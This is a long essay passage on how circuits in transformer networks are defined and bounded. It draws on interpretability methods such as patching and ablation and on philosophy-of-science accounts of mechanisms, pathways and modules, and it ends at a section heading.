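# Circuits in neural networks: causal pathways across layers or bounded modules

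## Circuits in a transformer and the problem of where they end

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data. People don't choose the weights by hand, so they don't know in advance what any of them does. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a set of connected parts inside the network that together produce it. The behaviour can be as simple as completing the phrase "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

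Most of this research now deals with transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The parts of a transformer circuit usually lie in several layers and communicate through a channel that every other part of the model also uses, so it is unclear where one circuit stops and the rest of the network begins. It is also unclear whether a circuit is a component of the network, as a fuel pump is a component of a car, or only a route that researchers have traced through parts with many uses.

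### One token's way through the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as a teaching example. Given this prompt, the model predicts the next token from what it has computed at the position of the last token, "in".

The computation at that position starts by looking up the token's embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, learned in training for each token in the vocabulary. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this vector as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

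The model then applies a stack of layers, each with two stages. The attention heads act first, in parallel, and move information between positions. A head at "in" computes a score for every token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions to the stream at "in". If most of the weight falls on "Colosseum", the head carries information about the landmark to "in", where the model makes its prediction.

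The layer's other stage is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of values, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each value. Each entry in this longer list is a neuron. A second matrix brings the list back to the original length, and the block adds the result to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which heads route information and MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

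Both stages add to the stream, and neither overwrites it. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two stages in layer $k$, then the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right).$$

The attention term is itself a sum, with one contribution from each head. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which for a fixed input mostly just reweights the contributions.)

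### Why connections skip layers

Because the parts only add to a running sum, the output of a head in layer 2 stays in that sum through all the following layers unless a later part adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and heads do this, clearing space for other outputs. If nothing has cancelled the head's output, a part in layer 20 can take it directly as input, and the layers between don't need to play any role.

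Let $W_O$ be the matrix with which an earlier part writes to the residual stream and $W_I$ the matrix with which a later part reads from it. The product $W_I W_O$ describes how far the later part picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, and every pair of layers has them, however far apart. The product may be close to zero. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. Still, the architecture itself rules out few connections. A later part cannot feed an earlier one, and heads in the same layer cannot feed each other.

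A transformer can be represented as a directed graph with no loops. The nodes are its parts, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the second can read the output of the first. For Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Almost every pair of these is a possible edge, which gives nearly 700,000 edges. A candidate circuit is defined by which edges are kept and which are cut. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) represents this choice as a string of ones and zeros, where a one keeps the edge's normal message and a zero replaces it with the message from an altered input. A string of 700,000 binary digits allows $2^{700{,}000}$ candidates, so the wiring alone is not enough to identify a circuit.

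### Nodes, features and superposition

Researchers can also treat single neurons, rather than heads and MLP blocks, as nodes. At that level, the models in Li and Subramani's study have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that what a node or an edge stands for depends on the architecture and on the level of detail the user chooses.

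Many researchers would prefer the nodes to be features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the space of activations (the values a network computes on a given input) that responds to a recognisable property of that input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, gives the example of a curve detector, a neuron that fires for curved boundaries at one orientation but not for straight lines. Another neuron in the network fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such "polysemantic" neurons make wiring diagrams hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

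The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons and heads. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer whose output the next layer spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Superposition is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Nearly perpendicular features interfere with each other slightly, which is tolerable as long as they rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small trained networks and showed that such networks can compute with features stored this way, for instance to take absolute values. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons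 can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Features are harder to use as nodes than neurons or heads, which can be inspected directly, because a direction that cuts across many neurons has to be found first. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding it takes an additional tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary). A circuit made of features therefore depends partly on the tool used to find them.

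### Ablation and patching

Researchers learn which nodes matter by interfering with them. Ablation, for example, replaces a node's output with something uninformative. If setting one head's output to zero makes the model stop answering "Rome", the answer depended on that head, but ablation doesn't show how. The activations also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place, and damage to any of this could spoil the answer.

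Patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that part of the model carries information about the landmark. Everything the two prompts share stays constant. Heimersheim and Nanda show that what the experiment locates depends on the choice of the other prompt. Using activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language, and switching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates what determines which attribute the model recalls.

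The replacement value matters too. Zero is an arbitrary choice and can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Two common alternatives are the part's average output over many prompts (mean ablation) and its output on some other prompt (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that, unlike zero ablation, both delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. This helps isolate one narrow task from, say, general grammar, but it also means that the choice of prompts partly determines what the experiment can find.

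The direction of the patch also affects which components appear to belong to a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a toy model, with a known circuit, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture by raising the logit of "Prize". No other components matter. If the experimenter starts from a normal run and patches in activations from random words, corrupting the head, the neuron or either of the two embeddings breaks the completion, so all of them look necessary. If the experimenter instead starts from a run on random words and patches in normal activations, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its normal value already includes what the earlier parts contributed. Restoring the head alone does nothing. The second test therefore identifies only the last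 node of the circuit that the first test identifies in full.

### From vision models to transformers

The word "circuit" entered this literature with the essay by Olah and colleagues in March 2020. Its glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, with neurons or directions as nodes and edges only between nodes in adjacent layers. That restriction is natural in a plain layered network, since each layer computes from the one before it. The examples were visual, such as a car detector that combines windows at the top of its field with wheels at the bottom. A larger circuit, four layers deep, detects dog heads. One chain of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, each inhibits the other, and a final set of neurons responds to both. Olah and colleagues derived these explanations from the weights and proposed testing them by changing the weights,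 since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the result.

Part of the team then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in 2021 the project turned from images to language, a shift that Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) document in *Mechanistic?*. That December, Elhage and colleagues published a paper on very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. The rule about adjacent layers no longer held, because the residual stream connects all layers. The paper also used the word "circuit" more broadly. A head's "QK circuit" determines which earlier token the head draws on, and its "OV circuit" determines how that token affects the prediction. Both are products of weight matrices within a single head. The same paper described induction heads, which work with heads in an earlier layer to continue a repeated pattern, so that after "ABABA" the model predicts "B". Barez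 and colleagues list both the QK circuit and the pairing of heads across layers as examples of circuits.

Definitions of a circuit also came to include behaviour between 2020 and 2026. The 2020 glossary does not mention it, so any subgraph would qualify. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calls it the subgraph "causally responsible for a given task" and notes that a part has traditionally counted as a member if ablating it hurts performance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* requires instead that the subgraph be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. All three describe a subgraph of the network's computational graph that researchers hold responsible for a stated behaviour. But contributing to a behaviour, being necessary for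 it and being sufficient for it are different conditions, and the toy Nobel circuit already meets one of them without meeting another.

### What belongs to a circuit, where it ends, and when two are the same

To individuate a thing is to say what belongs to it, where it ends, and when two descriptions refer to the same thing. None of these is easy for a circuit, though they are mostly easy for a car engine.

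Whether a component belongs to a circuit depends on the choice of nodes, replacement values and test, and some components are hard to classify under any test. Backup heads, for example, contribute little until another head fails, then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that this behaviour "does not fit well into our attempts of defining a circuit". Ablating only the backup head would suggest that it isn't part of the circuit, while ablating both heads would suggest that it is.

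Olah and colleagues already noted that their curve detectors had a long tail of weaker connections to other features beyond the main ones, which makes it unclear where the circuit ends. Superposition adds connections that may only reflect interference between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to moving from an explanation of one example to a general account of the model's circuits. A circuit also has to start and stop somewhere between the model's input and output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads explain only part of how a model gets from "ABABA" to "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

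Sometimes a circuit's boundary is an artefact of the prompts used to find it. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. To answer "Germany", the model also needs the parts that make the answer a country, but this patching cannot find them because both answers are countries. In the forum thread *What is a circuit?*, someone asks how crisp circuits are in practice, and the reply is "Generally, not crisp." Li and Subramani ask whether a circuit should instead be defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies from input to input.

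It can be unclear whether two circuits are the same even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Hadad and colleagues construct one with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. The output is the exclusive-or (XOR, written $\oplus$) of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. They choose the nodes so that the output always equals $x_2$. Node $v_1$ is $x_2$, so it reproduces the whole network alone. But $v_2$ is $x_1$ and $v_4$ is $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the XOR of these two is also $x_2$, because $x_1$ cancels. Both subgraphs match the network on every input, and removing any node from either would break the match, yet they have no node in common. Whether they count as one circuit or two depends on whether circuits are identified by their function or by their parts. Choosing $v_1$ because it is smaller would reflect a preference for short explanations,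 and the smaller circuit is not obviously a better description of how the network computes its output.

This also happens outside toy examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theorem on the existence of non-unique circuits in transformers. Li and Subramani ran two automated circuit-finding methods on six tasks in five language models, and measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

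### What turns on the answer

Engineers who want to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model can disable its circuit without affecting anything else if the circuit is a bounded part with its own function. But if the circuit is one of several routes through shared parts, disabling it may damage unrelated abilities and still leave the behaviour reachable by another route. For the same reason, disabling a circuit proves that a model lacks a capability only if the model had no other way to produce the behaviour.

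The evidence so far gives reason for caution about editing. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues studied methods that use a form of patching to find the layer where a model stores a fact, then change the weights to alter the fact. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports their finding that the layer where patching localises a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature, so even a successful intervention can mislead about how the model normally works. Barez and colleagues regard the gap between locating a mechanism and controlling the behaviour as an open challenge, not a fundamental barrier. Li and Subramani expect edits to shared weight matrices to affect other tasks,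 but say their results apply less directly to interventions that shift a single direction in activation space without altering whole components.

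## Mechanism, pathway and module as three different notions

The words "mechanism", "pathway" and "module" have separate histories in biology, psychology and the philosophy of science, and something can easily be a mechanism or a pathway without being a module. An engineer who disables a circuit and expects the rest of the model to work as before is treating the circuit as a module. A researcher who traces how information about the Colosseum reaches the last token is describing something closer to a pathway. The term "mechanistic interpretability" suggests that both are looking for mechanisms.

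### Mechanisms

Current philosophical work on mechanisms goes back to a 2000 article by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. Philosophers in this tradition, the "new mechanists", think that scientists mostly explain things by finding the mechanisms responsible for them. Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, uses a deliberately permissive definition from 2017. A mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose activities and interactions, given how they fit together, are responsible for that phenomenon.

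Signalling between two nerve cells is a common example of a mechanism. When one neuron fires, it releases neurotransmitter molecules from small sacs called vesicles. The molecules diffuse across the gap, and some bind to receptors on the second neuron, making it more or less likely to fire. The vesicles, molecules and receptors are the parts, and releasing, diffusing and binding are their activities. The organisation includes the order of the stages, the positions of the receptors and the rates of diffusion. Many of the parts have mechanisms of their own. An ion channel, for instance, opens because of what its molecules do.

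A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that a worm has mechanisms only for the things it does, like backing away from a touch. They also think of a mechanism as more a process than an object. A clock's ticking, unlike the clock itself, is a process with a beginning, an end and stages in between. People can say which pieces of a stopped clock belong to its mechanism only because they know what those pieces do when the clock runs.

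### Testing whether a part belongs

Much of what is inside a worm has nothing to do with its backing away. Craver's term for the parts that do contribute is "constitutively relevant", and Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* contains a test for them, called mutual manipulability. Suppose a system $S$ does something, $\psi$, and one of its parts, $X$, does something else, $\varphi$. To establish that $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing, it is enough to show three things:

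1. $X$ is part of $S$.
2. Some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing.
3. Some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the sensory neuron ALML responds to touches on the head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher removes the neuron and finds that the worm no longer reverses when touched, while in a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm's head and records from the neuron during the reversal.

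Condition 3 turned out to be a problem. Craver had borrowed the idea of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. Such an intervention tests whether A causes B by changing A in a way that can affect B only through A. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversing, and an experimenter can't change the reversal as a whole without already changing some of its parts. A whole also can't cause its own parts. In David Lewis's example, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half.

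In response, Craver and colleagues redescribed the experiments. They now treat the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$ (the tap), and ends with an output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$ (the backward movement). The new test, "matched interlevel experiments", has four conditions:

1. When the experimenter supplies the input but blocks the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
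2. When the experimenter stimulates the part directly, the output occurs.
3. When the experimenter supplies the input and the output follows, the part is active too.
4. The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and in an overlapping range.

Each of the first three is an ordinary causal experiment, so the problem about wholes and parts does not arise. A part that passes lies causally between the input and the output, and according to Craver and colleagues, constitutive relevance is just this causal position.

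The matching condition is needed because an experimenter can make a part do things it never does naturally. Suppose touching a worm makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts. If the experimenter instead drives the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second and the worm turns, the result reveals little about what the bursts do. The experimenter might also stimulate the neuron until it dies of overexcitation, which a light touch with a hair could not cause. Zero ablation in a transformer raises the same worry, because a component's output may never be zero in normal operation.

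Passing the test is sufficient for being a component, but not necessary. A person with two kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of the blood plasma, because the other kidney takes over. The lost kidney was still part of the mechanism. Backup heads in transformers cause the same difficulty. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails the test for another reason. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, but stimulating the bracket can't make the bicycle move, because the bracket only has to stay in place. Craver and colleagues count it as a component anyway, and they think every mechanism depends on stable structures like this.

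This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know where a mechanism ends. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, note that if something fails the new test, nothing follows about whether it belongs to the mechanism. Craver's 2007 book had used the old test to exclude things as well as include them. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when people think, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from thinking, so by the old test the change in blood flow isn't part of the mechanism.

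Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes the test without ever carrying anything from input to output. The input always switches on a bypass. What the part does depends on background conditions:

- In context 1 the part is on regardless of the input, and the output needs both the part and the bypass.
- In context 2 the input doesn't affect the part, and the output depends on the part alone.
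- In context 3 the input switches the part on, but the output depends on the bypass alone.

Blocking the part in context 1 stops the output, stimulating it in context 2 produces the output, and both the part and the output come on when the input is supplied in context 3. The part takes the same values throughout, so the matching condition also holds. Yet the input does not affect the output through the part in any context.

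The counterexample works only because the three experiments take place under different conditions. Baumgartner and Casini themselves describe the remedy, which is to hold the context fixed, block the bypass and check whether the input still affects the output. The counterexample is therefore a reason to combine experiments carefully, but it doesn't refute the idea that components lie between input and output. They drop that idea in their own theory, No De-Coupling, and define the components of a phenomenon as a minimal set of its parts such that nothing can ever change the phenomenon without also changing at least one of them. By this definition, both kidneys are components and the bicycle bracket is not. The definition also determines which parts lie outside a mechanism, but researchers can only support a claim that a part lies outside inductively, by searching at length for a set of components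 that includes it and failing to find one.

### Mechanisms that cross boundaries

None of these tests requires the parts of a mechanism to lie within a single boundary. Signalling between neurons, for example, takes place in two cells and the gap between them. Craver and colleagues also mention riverbank erosion and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue, processes that no single object contains. They suggest picturing the stages of a mechanism as a rope of entwined fibres instead of a chain, since processes branch, rejoin and include redundant paths. One component can also contribute at several stages, as the heart does in blood circulation.

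Mechanisms are distinguished by the phenomena they are responsible for, so two mechanisms can share most of their parts. Someone who asks about a different phenomenon will draw the mechanism's boundary in a different place. Evidence that a set of attention heads is the mechanism for some behaviour is therefore not by itself evidence that the set is a module.

### Modules by structure and by function

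The structural notion of a module comes largely from Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist. In the 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat moves easily between cubicles in the same room but slowly between rooms.

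If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$ and $k_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$, then

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j k_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

Suppose a building has two rooms with two cubicles each, and the heat exchange rate is $a$ between cubicles in the same room and $b$ between any two cubicles in different rooms. A temperature difference inside a room then decays at the rate $2a + 2b$, and a difference between the rooms' average temperatures decays at the rate $4b$. If $a$ is a hundred times $b$, differences inside a room disappear about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so predicting one room's temperature doesn't require knowing how heat is distributed inside the other.

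Near-decomposability is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on function. The rooms in this example don't have jobs, whereas Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* is about systems that do, such as vision and the parsing of speech. Fodor gave nine marks of a module. It deals with one kind of input, operates whether or not the person wants it to, and is fast. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps, and its outputs are fairly simple. It has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops at a characteristic pace. Fodor considered the remaining mark, informational encapsulation, the most important. It means that the module can't draw on everything the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

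Fodor didn't require a system to have all nine marks fully, so his notion also comes in degrees. It differs from Simon's because encapsulation limits only what gets into a module. The module's output can influence almost anything the person does next, and such strong outward influence would count against near-decomposability. A tightly connected cluster of parts, meanwhile, may have no identifiable task. A module in the full sense has stronger interactions inside than outside, a narrow interface with the rest of the system and a function of its own, and each of these needs separate evidence.

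### Ross's four features of a pathway

Biologists speak of many kinds of pathways, including metabolic, signalling and developmental ones. Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, identifies four features they share.

A pathway is a sequence of causal steps in a fixed order. Ross, in a preprint of *Causal concepts in biology*, uses the example of glycolysis, the process that turns glucose into pyruvate. Glucose first becomes glucose-6-phosphate, then fructose-6-phosphate, then fructose-1,6-bisphosphate. The cell can't skip a step or reverse the order.

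A pathway also needs something to flow along its steps, such as chemical material in metabolism, information in signalling or energy in an ecosystem. Researchers can often follow the flow by tagging the material and seeing where the tag ends up. Ross distinguishes this flow from causal influence, which passes along every causal relationship, including those in mechanisms. A pathway carries something further, such as cells or blood.

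Descriptions of pathways leave out most causal detail. A diagram of a metabolic pathway shows the substances but usually omits the enzymes, temperature and acidity that regulate their conversion, much as a road map omits traffic lights. By this standard, biochemists knew the whole glycolytic pathway in the 1930s. A complete mechanism requires far more detail. According to a biochemistry textbook that Ross quotes, the complete mechanism of a single enzyme includes the structure of every intermediate, the rates of conversion between them and the energy contributed by each interacting group. According to the textbook, probably no enzyme meets these requirements yet.

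Finally, a pathway description emphasises that one thing leads to another, while a mechanism description uses many verbs such as "bind", "splice" and "push" to show how.

### The argument that pathways are not mechanisms

Ross doesn't deny that mechanisms matter in biology. The target is the view, common among new mechanists, that the word "mechanism" can do the work of all the other causal terms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

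1. When biologists call something a mechanism, they usually mean a system whose behaviour they can explain through its parts, in detail and with attention to forces and actions.
2. When they call something a pathway, they mean a sequence with the four features above.
3. A pathway is not just an unfinished description of a mechanism, since biologists regard some pathways as complete without the missing detail.
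4. The two can vary independently. Different species can carry out the same metabolic pathway with different enzymatic reactions, while blood vessels and lymph vessels are different pathways with similar mechanical properties.
5. Biologists investigate the two in different ways.
6. Some questions have answers that cite pathways and that further detail about mechanisms would not improve.
7. So pathways are a distinct kind of causal structure, and an account of explanation in biology should treat them separately.

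Mechanisms and pathways differ in how researchers set their boundaries. To find a mechanism, researchers choose a system and an effect, then "drill down" to the parts that produce the effect and leave out whatever doesn't contribute. To find pathways, they can start with a set of entities and "expand out", tracing what connects to what before choosing anything to explain. The result is a map of available connections, like those in metabolic databases, which people can later consult for many questions. Such a map has no natural endpoint, and the start and finish of any one pathway on it may be arbitrary.

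For premise 6, Ross relies mainly on a study of selenium, which is toxic at high levels, in San Francisco Bay. One species of fish contained a lot of selenium while others did not. In Ross's simplified version, the contaminated fish is at the end of a food chain that begins with clams, which are high in selenium. The other fish depend on crustaceans, which are low in it. If those fish also fed on the clam chain, they would be contaminated too. How a fish catches its prey or metabolises selenium does not affect this difference between the species, as long as the feeding links stay the same.

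This is a convincing case for the researchers' question of why some fish and not others, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant to the fish in general. To explain why selenium builds up in tissue at all, or how to stop it, someone would need the details that the food web leaves out.

### Glennan's reply

Glennan accepts much of what Ross says about explanation, but thinks the argument treats features of descriptions as features of the world. Detail is a property of a description. A biologist may describe protein synthesis or the circulatory system more or less fully, but neither is itself more detailed than the other. Emphasis also comes from the people giving the description. So two of Ross's three features of mechanisms, and the corresponding features of pathways, show that biologists use different kinds of model, not that mechanisms and pathways are different things in the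 world. Without those features, Ross's pathway is a sequence of causal steps, which is a mechanism on the permissive definition.

Glennan then argues that "pathway" is ambiguous. The London Underground illustrates the three meanings:

- A *g-path* (the "g" is for "geographic") is a lasting connection between places, such as a stretch of track. G-paths form networks, and these exist whether or not any trains are running.
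- A *route* is a way of getting from one place to another, such as a particular sequence of stations and changes. It is abstract, and a passenger could plan it without ever travelling.
- A *journey* is an actual trip, with a traveller and a series of events in time.

Only journeys are mechanisms, because only journeys involve activity. Tracks can be just part of the mechanism by which a train gets to the next station. Similar-looking diagrams can depict journeys, routes or g-paths. Glennan reads diagrams of steroid synthesis and food webs as diagrams of routes, because their arrows show the order of events. A food web doesn't show where in the habitat anything gets eaten. A diagram of the heart's vessels and chambers depicts g-paths, because it shows places and the connections between them. The same ambiguity arises with transformers, where the information passed between heads changes from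 prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed.

Glennan also points out that a pathway explanation may be incomplete. During an epidemic, a contact-tracing tree explains how a patient caught a virus through a chain of earlier patients. But if some people on the same chain were exposed and stayed healthy, the tree can't explain the difference, which depends on facts about the virus, the people and how transmission works.

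The reply is persuasive about detail and emphasis, but much of Ross's position still holds. Ross's maps of available connections depict g-paths or possible routes, so they are not mechanisms on Glennan's account either. Premise 5 also holds, because expanding out and drilling down are different ways to investigate whatever one thinks the world contains. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an actual passage along a pathway counts as a "mechanism", which depends on how broadly one uses the word.

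### How broadly to use the word "mechanism"

Ross anticipated that new mechanists might treat "mechanism" as a catch-all term, with pathways as one type among many, and gave three reasons against doing so. First, if any causal structure is a mechanism, the claim that mechanisms explain things means only that causes explain their effects. Second, biologists rarely call a simple causal chain a mechanism. Third, the broad use obscures the different analogies that guide biologists' reasoning, which compare mechanisms to machines and pathways to roads.

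Glennan answers that the broad sense of "mechanism" still excludes some things, such as road networks, and that a mechanistic explanation differs from merely stating that one event depends on another. Glennan also doubts that biologists have a single meaning in mind when they use the word. Moreover, a broad category can contain narrower kinds that call for different comparisons.

The evidence on usage favours Glennan. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, found three uses of "mechanism" in that field. The narrow one refers to detailed, small-scale physical causes, such as the workings of an ion channel. The broad one covers nearly any causal system, including large networks. The third is non-causal and covers mere correlates of a phenomenon. Ross and Bassett argue that neuroscientists should prefer the narrow sense, because the broad one does little more than separate causal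 systems from non-causal ones. They describe authors and journal reviewers who argue over whether a paper offers "mechanistic insight" without agreeing on what the phrase means. Such disputes are a good reason to say which sense one intends. But if neuroscientists still need persuading to prefer the narrow sense, their usage can't show that biologists already reject the broad one.

An intermediate position draws on explanatory practice in molecular biology. Its defenders agree with Ross that some causal structures are not mechanisms, but they rank mechanisms highest. They hold that a pathway helps to explain something to the extent that it has features of a mechanism, forms part of one or may lead researchers to one. This view fits cases where biologists map a pathway first and then look for the molecules that drive each step, but it fits the selenium case less well, because there the feeding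 links answer the question and further detail adds nothing.

The table lists what something needs in order to count as each of these things, and what it can do without.

| Notion | Requires | Does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, minimal sense | A phenomenon, and parts whose organised activities are responsible for it | A boundary around the parts, or parts with no other use |
| Mechanism, narrow sense | A system with a behaviour to explain, and a detailed account of how its parts produce it | Boundaries that stay the same when the question changes |
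| Pathway, with the four features | Causal steps in a fixed order, and something that flows along them | A fixed endpoint, or an account of how each step works |
| G-path network | Lasting connections between places | Any activity |
| Route | An ordered way from a start to a finish | An actual passage |
| Journey | A traveller and an actual sequence of events | A connection that existed beforehand |
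| Module, structural sense | Much stronger interactions inside than outside | A function |
| Module, functional sense | A task of its own, and limited access to outside information | Weak effects on the rest of the system |
| Module, full sense | Stronger interactions inside than outside, a narrow interface and a function of its own | Complete isolation |

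## Paths through the residual stream

If a transformer has no MLP blocks and its attention weights are held fixed, its output is exactly a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the prediction. This is the strongest technical argument for treating circuits as pathways. The paths follow from how the network computes, so researchers can list them before choosing a behaviour to explain.

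### From layers to paths

Elhage and colleagues derive the sum by imagining two runs of an attention-only transformer on the same prompt. The first run saves every head's attention weights. In the second, each head uses its saved weights instead of computing new ones. The output is the same, but the logits are now a linear function of the input tokens, so they can be split into terms with ordinary algebra.

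Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let $A^h_{ij}$ be the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head multiplies the vector it reads at $j$ by a learned matrix, $W^h_{OV}$, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. After the first layer the stream is

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The second layer does the same thing to $x'$. If $g$ stands for a head in the second layer and $h$ for a head in the first, the result is

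$$x''_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV}\, x_j + \sum_g \sum_j A^g_{ij} W^g_{OV}\, x_j + \sum_{g,h} \sum_{j,k} A^g_{ij} A^h_{jk}\, W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV}\, x_k .$$

Multiplying each term by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives its contribution to the logits. The lone $x_i$ is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. It can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The single sums over $h$ and $g$ contain the paths through one head, and the double sum contains the paths through a head in each layer.

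Two layers with 12 heads each give 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two, or 169 in total. The total is 13 × 13 because a path can go through any of the 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer. Twelve layers therefore give $13^{12}$ paths, about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, without counting the different token positions a path could visit. Each head lies on $13^{11}$ of them, about 1.8 trillion, so ablating one head cuts a thirteenth of all paths.

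Nobody could inspect that many paths, so the pathway view is only useful if few of them matter, and there is some evidence that few do. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the same decomposition before Elhage and colleagues and used it to compare short paths with long ones. They trained small transformers, with six layers and two or three heads per layer, on three tasks: memorising random labels, sorting letters, and identifying which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. After training, they computed the output from randomly sampled paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, about three quarters of the paths go through at least 11 heads, so a similar result there would make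 most paths negligible. But random samples only show what typical long paths do, and a few long paths could still matter in a large model.

The paths also aren't independent. Attention weights depend on the prompt, so changing one token can change the weights along many paths. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) is about how a network learns to combine such paths. Its simplified model is linear in the matrices that determine what heads copy, but attention makes its output a highly nonlinear function of the input.

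### Where MLP blocks break the sum

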